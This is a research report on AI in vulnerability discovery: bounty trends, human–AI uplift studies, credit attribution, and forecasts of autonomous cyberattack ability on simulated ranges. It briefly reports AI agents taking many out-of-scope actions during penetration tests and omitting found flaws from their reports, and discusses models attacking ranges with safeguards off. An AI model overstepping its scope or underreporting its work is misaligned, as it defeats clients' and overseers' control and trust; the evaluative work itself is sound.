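Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes knowledge of how people use the software. Stenberg considers AI still weak at this, though he adds that human reporters get it wrong too. Reviewing findings can also cost far more than generating them. His slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*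 (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings shrank to 99 checked reports for six projects.

AI-assisted searches have also produced the most valuable recent reports. *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) attributes 35 published curl vulnerabilities to AISLE's engineers and their tools, more than any other group or person has found. Stenberg credits both the accurate findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. Like most bounty records, this one does not show how much the tools and the engineers each contributed.

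### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub responded to the growing number of reports by cutting its public rewards. From 27 July 2026 they fell by at least half at every level of severity, according to Krčmář, in *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*. The reward for a critical flaw dropped from between $20,000 and $30,000 to $10,000. GitHub (2026) also created a permanent invitation-only programme for researchers who consistently do good work, with faster replies and $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. GitHub's stated aims were to reduce noise and make the programme more rewarding for serious researchers.

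HackerOne has made a similar change to its queue. Its chief executive explains in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) that researchers with a record of valid, original reports now go first, while others wait longer.

These rules make sense if a researcher's past record predicts the quality of their next report. They also make bounty data harder to interpret, because established researchers will earn more than newcomers for identical flaws. A growing income gap therefore won't show that established researchers' skill has become more valuable.

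### A reporter's first vulnerability

Greg Otto, a reporter at the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience and had never looked for a vulnerability. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (November 2026), he describes finding one in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress with more than 40,000 active installations. It was a cross-site request forgery, which can let an attacker use a logged-in administrator's browser to make changes the administrator didn't intend.

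The AI supplied much of what an expert's intuition normally would. Otto wanted a target that people cared about but that thousands of experts hadn't already searched. Google's Gemini pointed him to well-regarded software complex enough to hide a mistake, and then to tools that manage files. He agreed partly because he knew attackers had exploited similar products, and he settled on WPIDE. The AI then told him what to do and explained unfamiliar terms. Otto compares following it to using directions on a map.

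He reported the flaw to Patchstack, a company that catalogues WordPress vulnerabilities. Patchstack validated the report within 24 hours, and the flaw received an entry in the public CVE catalogue. This outside check makes the story much stronger evidence than a novice's claim alone.

Otto was a novice using 2026 models, a combination that neither RAND's trial nor its rerun tested. But he was one person, and a reporter who found nothing after six hours would have had less reason to write about it. He also covers cybersecurity, which probably helped him choose a sensible target and know where to report the flaw. His main contribution may have been deciding to look, since he didn't test whether an agent could have found the flaw without him.

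### Do people who use the same models miss the same flaws?

Sprague argues that when everyone relies on the same few models, everyone inherits their blind spots, and capable attackers will look for flaws there. If you run a model a hundred times, she writes, "you get variations of one kind", whereas thousands of independent people start from ideas that no model shares. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) includes her example of a refund process open to abuse. Finding such a flaw requires understanding what the business intended.

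HackerOne makes money by connecting companies with human researchers, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Some independent evidence supports it. Stenberg's slides list duplicates as a consequence of several people running the same tools, and in May he wrote that AI had found only familiar kinds of error in curl. In the matched-pair penetration tests, nearly all the testers who got into the internal network with AI used the same route.

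But in the same experiment, testers using the same model got quite varied results. The 20 assisted testers made about 306 valid findings covering 104 distinct flaws, so on average only about three testers found each flaw. This variety may have come from the testers' different choices or from the model behaving differently each time.

One AI system can also find what another missed. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg posted that Claude Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's system then found the six vulnerabilities in the table above. Fort works for AISLE, so he too has a commercial interest, but Stenberg's posts were public and came before the result. The comparison is still slightly unfair to Mythos, since curl had already fixed what Mythos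 had found earlier.

The empty result also didn't mean that Anthropic's tools had reached their limit. About six weeks later, curl announced its first high-severity vulnerability since 2023 in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Stenberg says in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that Anthropic found it, but he doesn't say which model the company used or how much its staff guided the search. The next model, or the same model with different instructions, may find a flaw that one run misses, and Sprague herself accepts a different model or method as an independent check.

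Sprague also notes that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier, and argues that payouts would be falling if AI were displacing people. However, HackerOne pays researchers who use AI, so payouts would also rise if AI did most of the work and people collected the rewards. Comparing human-only reports with the rest would help to distinguish these explanations, but curl no longer seems to receive human-only reports.

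## How much experts gain and how to divide the credit

Bug-bounty records don't separate a hunter's work from the AI's. Four of the other sources compare people with AI to people without it, and their results at first seem to conflict on whether novices or experts gain more.

### Who gains more

| Comparison | Help | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial, easiest attack chain | Chatbots from 2025 | Completion rate up 18 points | Up 5 points |
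| Reverse-engineering study | Chat tool, mostly GPT-4o | Understanding rate up from 0.04 to 0.07 | About 0.08 with or without AI |
| NeuroGrid contest | Agents from 2025 | All teams: 3.2 times the solve rate, 1.4 times the speed | Top 5%: 1.69 times the solve rate, 4.1 times the speed |
| Matched penetration testers | Agent from 2026 | Higher score with AI in at least 5 of 7 pairs | Higher score with AI in at least 11 of 13 pairs |

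RAND's trial and the reverse-engineering study measured larger gains for novices than for experts, but neither showed reliably that the gains differed. In NeuroGrid, elite teams gained more from AI only in speed. The AI teams' proportional advantage in challenges solved was smaller near the top of the rankings.

Yu and colleagues didn't break down the matched pairs by experience, but at most two of the 20 pairs went against the tester with AI. Assuming both members of each pair had the same level of experience, the tester with AI did better in at least 11 of the 13 pairs with sustained or extensive experience. Testers with AI also had findings on an average of 5.7 machines, compared with 2.6 for their partners, and covered more machines in 16 of the 20 pairs. The gain was therefore broad, though it may have been larger for either more or less experienced testers.

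The type of assistant may explain some of the disagreement. A chat tool mostly supplies knowledge, such as what a function does or what to try first, and experts already have much of that. An agent also does some of the work. An expert with eight hours to examine an unfamiliar network probably lacks time more than knowledge, and can have an agent test ideas the expert would otherwise have to put off. If this explanation is right, chat tools should help novices most and agents should help nearly everyone, which is roughly what the four comparisons found. But the comparisons also differed in their tasks, models and years, so the explanation remains a guess until someone tests both kinds of assistant with both novices and experts.

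Task difficulty also affects who appears to gain more from AI. Even if AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by four, its help could have looked larger for novices on RAND's easiest chain, and it can look larger for experts on harder tasks.

| Task | Novice, without and with AI | Novice's gain | Expert, without and with AI | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30%, 63% | 33 points | 90%, 97% | 7 points |
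| Medium | 5%, 17% | 12 points | 50%, 80% | 30 points |
| Hard | 0.5%, 2% | 1.5 points | 10%, 31% | 21 points |

In absolute terms, AI raises the novice's chance of success more than the expert's on the easy task, but less on the medium and hard tasks, so a study's conclusion about who gains most could depend on the difficulty of its tasks. In relative terms, the novice gains more on all three tasks, although on the hard one the novice's chance nearly quadruples and still reaches only 2%. RAND's figures come from the easiest of its chains, and the two programs in the reverse-engineering study were small, so both studies may have resembled the easy task.

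Self-selection affects only NeuroGrid, where teams chose which competition to enter. The other three studies assigned AI at random. Without NeuroGrid, the table has no evidence that the most skilled people gain more than others, and NeuroGrid's result for elite teams is based on six AI teams.

### Very few experts took part

RAND's trial was about less skilled attackers, and the self-described experts in the reverse-engineering study used an assistant from 2024. Only three people with extensive professional experience used an agent in the matched-pair study, and the campus CTF study had three self-rated experts. The ten professionals who competed against ARTEMIS had stronger records, but none worked with it.

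None of these studies chose people for their record of finding serious flaws and then tested them both with and without a modern agent. Claims about how such agents affect the best searchers therefore depend on a handful of people and on individual accounts like Heelan's.

Practitioners' opinions are easier to find. In the survey that accompanied the matched-pair study, 93% of those who answered used language models in more than a quarter of cases when analysing vulnerabilities and choosing a direction of attack. Only 44% thought a model could do this alone or with limited checking. Hunches should matter most in choosing a direction, and most respondents still think the job needs human experts. They may be right, but they are not neutral judges of whether their own work is necessary.

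### Uplift, human contribution and synergy

If *H* is the result people get alone, *A* the result AI gets alone and *C* the result they get together, uplift is *C* − *H* and human contribution is *C* − *A*. Synergy is *C* minus the larger of *H* and *A*.

Synergy equals the smaller of uplift and human contribution, so a combination has synergy only if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The matched-pair study is the only one here that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, using the same model on the same task.

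| Measure | People alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Human contribution | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 | +39.2 | −10.05 | −10.05 |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 22 | 15.3 | +9.7 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Had findings on internal machines | 15% | 0% | 65% | +50 points | +65 points | +50 points |

Working with people slightly lowered the AI's score, but the combination did far better than people or AI alone at getting inside the network. A client who wants a long list of flaws would care more about the score, while one who wants to know whether an intruder could reach the internal machines would care more about access.

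The results differ again for out-of-scope actions, where fewer is better. People alone averaged 0.4 each, people with AI averaged 25, and the AI alone took 73. Working with a person apparently reduced the AI's out-of-scope actions by about two-thirds, but a client worried about such actions would still do best to hire a person without AI.

All the figures for AI alone come from one run. If luck added just over ten points to that run's score, about the value of two high-severity findings, the negative human contribution to the score disappears. The figure for access is even less certain. By the usual 5% standard, one failure can't rule out a true success rate as high as 95%, so the human contribution to access could be anywhere from +65 to −30 percentage points.

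The 2017 fuzzing experiment gives a clearer example of synergy. The automated system crashed 36 programs by itself, and people helped it crash 20 more. All 20 count as synergy, because people alone crashed only one program.

### Human–AI combinations outside security

Synergy of that kind is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from experiments, most of which used older, non-generative AI. It measured differences in standard deviations to make different tests comparable. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

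Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without it. But they did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than the better of people alone and AI alone.

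The second comparison uses only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Choosing the better of two measured averages also tends to pick one that was raised by chance. If people and AI were equally good, and each average came from 50 attempts, this would understate synergy by about 0.08, so it can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

The pooled figures are a weak guide to any particular task because about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

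In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people gained more from AI when the AI alone was better at the task than they were, which fits the large uplift in the matched-pair scores. People and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of the work. The 2017 experiment divided the work like this, whereas some players in the campus CTF only passed text between the AI and a computer. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as hypotheses, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

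### Why credit has no single correct split

Suppose a person and an AI system together find a flaw that neither would have found alone. Uplift and human contribution are then one discovery each, so adding them counts the same discovery twice. If each could have found the flaw alone, both measures are zero, and neither gets any credit.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit into shares that always sum to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount they improve the result when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. When there are two contributors and both are necessary, each gets half. In the 2017 experiment, people add one crashed program if they come first and 20 if they come second, so they get credit for 10.5 of the 56 crashed programs, or 19%.

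Applying the rule to the matched-pair study gives people 13% of the credit for the average score and 62% for getting inside the network, even though both calculations cover the same people, model and eight hours.

The shares under this rule also depend on what counts as a separate contributor. If a discovery needed a person, a model and the software that lets the model use tools, each gets a third. Counting the model and its software as one contributor raises the person's share to a half for the same work. An equal split also ignores effort. A bug hunter who typed one essential sentence gets as much credit as one who spent a month on an essential analysis.

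A claim like "the AI did 80% of the work" can't be checked unless it comes with a measure of work, a list of contributors and a rule for dividing credit among them. Uplift and human contribution are more useful because they measure how the result would change without the AI and without the person, respectively.

### Names in vulnerability records

The CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has a standard format in which publishers can list credits and give each one a role. A finder identifies the flaw, a reporter passes it on, and an analyst checks it. Publishers can also credit tools used in the discovery under a "tool" role.

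That role doesn't show how much the tool did. A fuzzer that only showed an expert where to read and an agent that searched alone for a week could have identical entries. A publisher might also name the agent as the finder. There is no separate role for the person who chose the target, and both the credits and their roles are optional.

Many publishers leave credits out of their vulnerability records. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, counted the 4,889 records published in a two-week period and found credits in 47% of them. GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux project published 1,424 of these records and credited nobody in them. GitHub names reporters on its own web pages but doesn't copy the names into the standard record. Syed also traced 43 records with credits into the US National Vulnerability Database, and the credits were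 missing from all 43 copies.

The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied on the mailing list that this was a known problem, because almost none of the fields are required. After Syed's next message, Kroah-Hartman concluded that he was talking to a bot. Syed published the scripts and raw data, so others can check the count even if a bot wrote the messages.

The gaps make credits a poor basis for counting AI discoveries. A count based on credits would miss every flaw in Syed's sample that was in the Linux kernel, where Heelan and o3 found their flaw.

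Credits that mention AI tend to be vague. According to Bragg (2026), in *Daily Drop (1296)*, Apple credited one flaw to the company Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". This wording shows that all three had some part in the discovery, but not who suspected the flaw or who confirmed it.

Finders' own accounts can be more informative. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ messaging software and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Sunkavally gave Claude only a few basic prompts, but he also set up a copy of the software for it to test its ideas on, and he says much of what Claude finds isn't worth reporting. Of the three roles, he did the organising, Claude did the innovating, and they shared the selecting. The 20% is his impression, and it may not include his decision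 to look at ActiveMQ.

### Logs, hints and overlap

Logs of a joint search record what the person said. In the matched-pair study, the two experts who labelled the testers' interventions agreed well on their purpose, scoring 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less well, at 0.71, on how the AI's path changed afterwards. The largest share of interventions, 31%, came while testers were trying to extend access they already had, which fits the finding that people helped most with getting deeper into the network.

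Even with a complete log, it is unclear how to divide the credit between the tester and the AI. One tester approved a connection test that the AI had proposed, and the test revealed a route into the internal networks. The AI might have run the test anyway if it hadn't needed approval. Another tester reminded the AI to check for earlier results, and it found several flaws that it had discovered but that were missing from its reports. Without the reminder, the client might never have heard of them.

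To learn what a hunch contributed, researchers have to run the search again without it. Lin and colleagues came close to this when they gave ARTEMIS hints, but they already knew the hints were right. In a better test, experts would write down their hunches before anyone searched. For each hunch, researchers would then run the AI several times with it, without it, and with a plausible but wrong hunch. The runs with wrong hunches would show how much an expert's mistake hinders the search.

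Overlap between separate searches also helps divide the credit, though for groups of flaws rather than single discoveries. In the matched-pair study, for example, the two groups of testers found 46 flaws in common, so unaided human work was clearly not the only way to find them.

### Google's "likely AI-discovered" flaws

Anyone counting AI discoveries has to sort thousands of flaws with little evidence about each. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, attributed 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. Researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January. If every month had matched January, Garrity's count would be about 3.5% of the six-month total.

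Monthly disclosures doubled by July, and AI is a likely cause. Garrity suspects AI caused a 563% rise in disclosures for Chrome, though he had no confirmation of which tools Google used. The count of 1,061 therefore probably misses many AI discoveries. But Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, notes that some open-source projects now assign catalogue numbers automatically, which can inflate the totals.

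On 30 September, Google's security analysts published the most prominent attempt to compare the two kinds of flaw, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that half of the flaws Google considered "likely AI-discovered" led to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network. The share among other flaws was 26%. Google rated 39% of the likely AI-discovered flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest. The shares rated high risk were nearly equal, at 4% and 3%, so most of the difference was in medium-risk flaws.

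The word "likely" means the label is a judgement, and Mascellino's account doesn't give the criteria for it. The other group contains every flaw without the label, including those whose finders used AI and didn't mention it. Google acknowledges that public data undercount AI discoveries.

This undercount could bias the comparison in either direction. If a fifth of the unlabelled flaws also came from AI, and half of those allowed remote code execution, then 20% of the flaws found without AI would allow it, rather than 26%, and the gap would be wider than published. But finders may be more likely to mention AI when the result is impressive, which would make the labelled flaws more serious than AI discoveries in general.

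The label also covers very different amounts of human help. Google's example of an autonomous discovery is a flaw that an agent called Hacktron AI found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw Sunkavally found with an agent could reasonably get the same label, although he prompted the agent and judged its results.

Google explains much of the difference in risk by how researchers choose targets, since they tend to send agents to critical software rather than run broad scans for minor problems. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes the analysts as saying that agents can uncover severe flaws when someone directs them at "critical attack surfaces". If so, whoever chose the targets deserves part of the credit for the severity of the flaws. Comparing AI and other discoveries within the same product, as Groß did with an agent and a fuzzer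 on V8, would remove most of this effect.

Evidence of AI in an attack can be just as hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google linked a criminal group's attack script to AI because of the script's structure. That structure is good evidence that AI helped write the script but weaker evidence about who found the flaw. The Decoder nevertheless credits AI with the discovery in its headline, *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack after AI was used to discover a zero-day exploit*.

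### Failed hunches, repeated runs and borrowed expertise

People rarely publish hunches that led nowhere. If a researcher follows 30 hunches in a year and three lead to flaws, readers may see only those three and conclude that the researcher has remarkable intuition. A success rate of one in ten might still be excellent, but nobody can judge it without knowing about the other 27. Failed AI searches often go unreported too, since companies prefer to announce discoveries. But each run leaves a log, which makes failures easier to count, and both Heelan and Carlini's team reported how many runs they made. Published cases may therefore overstate the success rate of human hunches more than that of AI searches.

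Repeated runs can also make an instruction seem helpful when it made no difference. In Heelan's narrower test, o3 found the known flaw in 8% of runs. At that rate, ten runs would have a 57% chance of at least one success. If someone changed the instructions before each run, the last change before the success would seem to have caused it, even if none of the changes had any effect. Similarly, one model can look better than another only because it had more attempts.

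Tools can also contain expertise from people who took no part in the search. Fuzzilli reflects Groß's judgement about where JavaScript engines tend to fail. The Decoder describes a plug-in for Claude built from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases recorded on the Chinese platform WooYun. An agent using it might work without human help and still benefit from people's earlier discoveries. Language models also learn from published research on vulnerabilities, so no AI-only condition is free of human expertise.

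The source of the tool's knowledge matters little for measuring human contribution, because the AI-only result shows what the tool achieves without a person present. But experts whose methods have become part of the tool get no credit under this measure. An expert who teaches an agent everything they know could greatly improve its results while reducing their own measured contribution to zero.

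## Forecasting autonomous attack capability and uplift to skilled attackers

Forecasting AI's effect on cyberattacks means predicting three quantities: what AI will achieve alone, how much it will add to a novice's results, and how much it will add to an expert's. These don't have to rise together, and the gain to experts can even grow while experts are becoming unnecessary.

### How the three forecasts fit together

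If *A* is again the result AI gets alone, *H* the result a person gets alone and *C* the result they get together, then

*C* − *H* = (*A* − *H*) + (*C* − *A*).

Uplift is the AI's lead over the unaided person plus whatever the person adds beyond the AI's performance alone. Separate tests of AI and people are enough to measure the first part, but measuring the second requires testing them together.

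The hypothetical figures below show the chance of success at one difficult attack, at three stages of AI progress.

| Stage | AI alone | Novice, without and with AI | Expert, without and with AI | Expert's uplift | Expert's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 1%, 3% | 40%, 50% | 10 points | 49 points |
| Middle | 30% | 1%, 30% | 40%, 70% | 30 points | 40 points |
| Late | 90% | 1%, 90% | 40%, 92% | 52 points | 2 points |

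The late-stage agent does almost as well alone as with an expert guiding it, so looking only at the expert's uplift could give the false impression that expertise is becoming more important.

From the middle stage on, a novice can't do better than giving the agent the whole task, so success depends on getting the agent and keeping it running. If only a fifth of novices could get the late-stage agent without its safeguards, the average success rate across all novices would be about 19% instead of 90%.

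Forecasting uplift to novices then largely means forecasting access. OpenAI gives only approved security users the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks in 2025. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but it doesn't claim that open-weight models will match the most recent jumps as quickly. A six-month lag would put the abilities GPT-6.2 Astra showed in November 2026 in open-weight models by about May 2027.

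### Zero Energy

AISI tests autonomous attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network where the designers had deliberately left a way through. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

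AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way through. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of the range's first use.

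| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least 78%, by the usual 5% standard.

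Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Nobody had planted a weakness, so the models had to guess where one might be before they could test for it, which is at least part of what experts use intuition for.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and although the network had automated defences, no security team was watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would. The test therefore can't show whether they could have broken in from outside or avoided detection. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

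Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', so there was less to navigate but there were also fewer ways in. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts, so the jump between generations may be smaller than the table suggests.

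The network took five months of human work to build. Some news coverage compared that with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed, but the comparison doesn't indicate how long human attackers would take to break into it.

An expert could not have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate here, because the model never failed. The expert could only have made it faster or cheaper, and halving the median cost would save only $84. That would pay for 1.4 hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues used in their comparison with ARTEMIS.

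### The length of tasks AI can complete

A cyber range gives a few dramatic results, whereas a time horizon summarises a model's performance on many smaller tasks. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. If that length is *h* today and doubles every *d* months, it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

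Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used this method on five sets of tasks that take experts between half a second and 25 hours. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later made another estimate with the help of ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
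|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | About 5 months | Best models: 6 minutes at 50% success |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | – |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16 minutes at 80% success |
| Lyptus Research, growth since 2024 | 5.7 months | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex: about 3 hours at 50% success |

The two studies' doubling times are much closer than their horizons. Lyptus Research's example models came out about seven months after Peters's estimate. His trend would have predicted a horizon of around 16 minutes by then, but theirs was three hours. Progress may have sped up, but the studies also used different tasks, so we can't simply extend one study's trend with a horizon from the other.

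AISI acknowledges weaknesses in its estimate. It measured expert times for just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the latest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. But the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

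The trend still failed to predict how soon models would solve AISI's longest tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, about five and a half doublings from the 16 minutes measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Growth at the February rate would have reached 12 hours in late 2027, and growth at the November rate in 2029. But within months, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and it can't yet tell whether the newest models are a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

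Like other autonomous scores, time horizons leave out what an expert could add.

### What experts expected

Another way to forecast uplift is to ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports expert estimates of how likely a criminal group is to succeed in building and using malicious software. The researchers set the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts then estimated its chance with an AI model that could solve CTF challenges of a given difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, seemed to add 5% to 10%. The group's chance would rise to between 30% and 35% if those figures are percentage points, but only to about 27% if they are proportional increases.

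Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk into more parts. For each of nine kinds of attack, they estimated expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Splitting attack risk into separate terms is useful because each forecast changes different ones. Autonomous agents mostly affect the number of attackers and attempts, while better tools may raise a skilled attacker's chance of success or lead them to go after a more valuable victim.

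With the AI of 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. But nine human experts gave estimates for only one kind of attack, and language models playing experts supplied the rest. The models' estimates were close to the humans' for chances of success, but often much lower for how many attackers and attempts AI would add. The comparison of low-level and high-level attackers therefore rests mostly on AI-generated opinion, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

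The human experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is a problem for a forecast, which is meant to describe AI systems more capable than those the experts have seen.

Official forecasts have had mixed success. In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would raise the volume and impact of attacks over two years, mostly by improving existing methods. In its next forecast, which ran to 2027, it called a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027, according to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*. It also expected AI to help both novices and skilled groups, with the skilled groups using it to develop zero-days. The prediction about fully automated attacks may hold for real attacks, since nobody was defending Zero Energy, but it now looks too cautious about what models would be able to do by the end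 of 2026.

### Safety thresholds

AI companies publish frameworks that list which model abilities would require stronger precautions. For cyberattacks, the main question is whether a framework measures what the model can do alone or how much it helps a person.

OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest cyber threshold, if the model can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating, but less on the first criterion than the second, because one simulated network can't show what a model would do to many real ones.

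Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had one cyber level for autonomy and another for uplift. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, and the uplift level if it could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack. The September 2025 version had a single uplift level, based on how much extra harm a model could be expected to cause.

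The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold. They listed cyber operations as a subject for further study and described the concern as models that could enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, which covers both uplift and autonomy without separating them. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison holds only as of those dates.

A threshold for autonomous attacks can miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model can break into almost any system, but only after an expert gives it one sentence of advice. Under a strict reading of "without human intervention", it falls below the threshold, although a hostile government with a few hundred experts could do enormous damage with it. An uplift threshold would cover this case, but a company would normally test uplift with human volunteers, which takes months, while testing the AI alone takes days.

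### Experts as multipliers

The case that experts will remain important is strongest for the hardest targets. In Irregular's tests of whether models can find new flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. Neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite.

Defenders are also using AI to remove the flaws that AI finds easily. The remaining flaws will increasingly be ones that current models miss, so an expert who can recognise them will have less competition.

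A good hunch is also worth more when many agents can follow it. If it raises each run's chance of success from 1% to 3%, it adds two expected successes in a hundred runs and twenty in a thousand. When experts had to do the searching themselves, they could follow only a few hunches a year.

However, a model's failure on Elite challenges doesn't show that an expert could have helped it succeed. Nobody has published results for experts working with GPT-6 Astra on those challenges. The difficulty levels also don't reliably predict how well AI will do, since the model did better on the hard challenges (39%) than on the medium ones.

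### A short period of usefulness

The rival view is that experts add a lot only for a short time, between when AI becomes useful on a task and when it can do the task without them. Time horizons give a rough idea of how long this period might last. Suppose AI's odds of success double whenever the horizon doubles, and experts matter most while its success rate is between 10% and 90%. The odds then have to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, which takes a little over six doublings. That is about 30 months at AISI's February rate and 51 months at its November rate.

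Recent test results suggest a shorter period. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in tests from 10 to 13 November. The period when an expert's help would have made the difference on this network may have lasted less than four months.

Lists of human strengths have also gone out of date quickly. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison between the team's agent and people on 54 CTF challenges. The agent needed nine minutes for the reverse-engineering challenges, which took people almost five days. It took about twice as long as people on cryptography, which the paper attributes to a lack of mathematical insight. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview was helping cryptographers find better attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of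 AES.

Many attacks don't need expert insight. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Attackers can do a great deal of harm this way, even if experts remain better at the most difficult targets.

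This view is well supported for self-contained technical tasks but less so for open-ended searches, where the next flaw can get harder to find as the AI improves. The period in which experts and AI are useful together could then end for one generation of targets and start again for the next.

### Experts as supervisors

A third view is that experts will stop doing the searching but keep an important role in choosing targets, checking results and setting limits. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a person who first carries out the AI's advice, then operates an agent, and finally supervises its strategy. They built the three systems they use to illustrate this change, so they aren't neutral judges of it.

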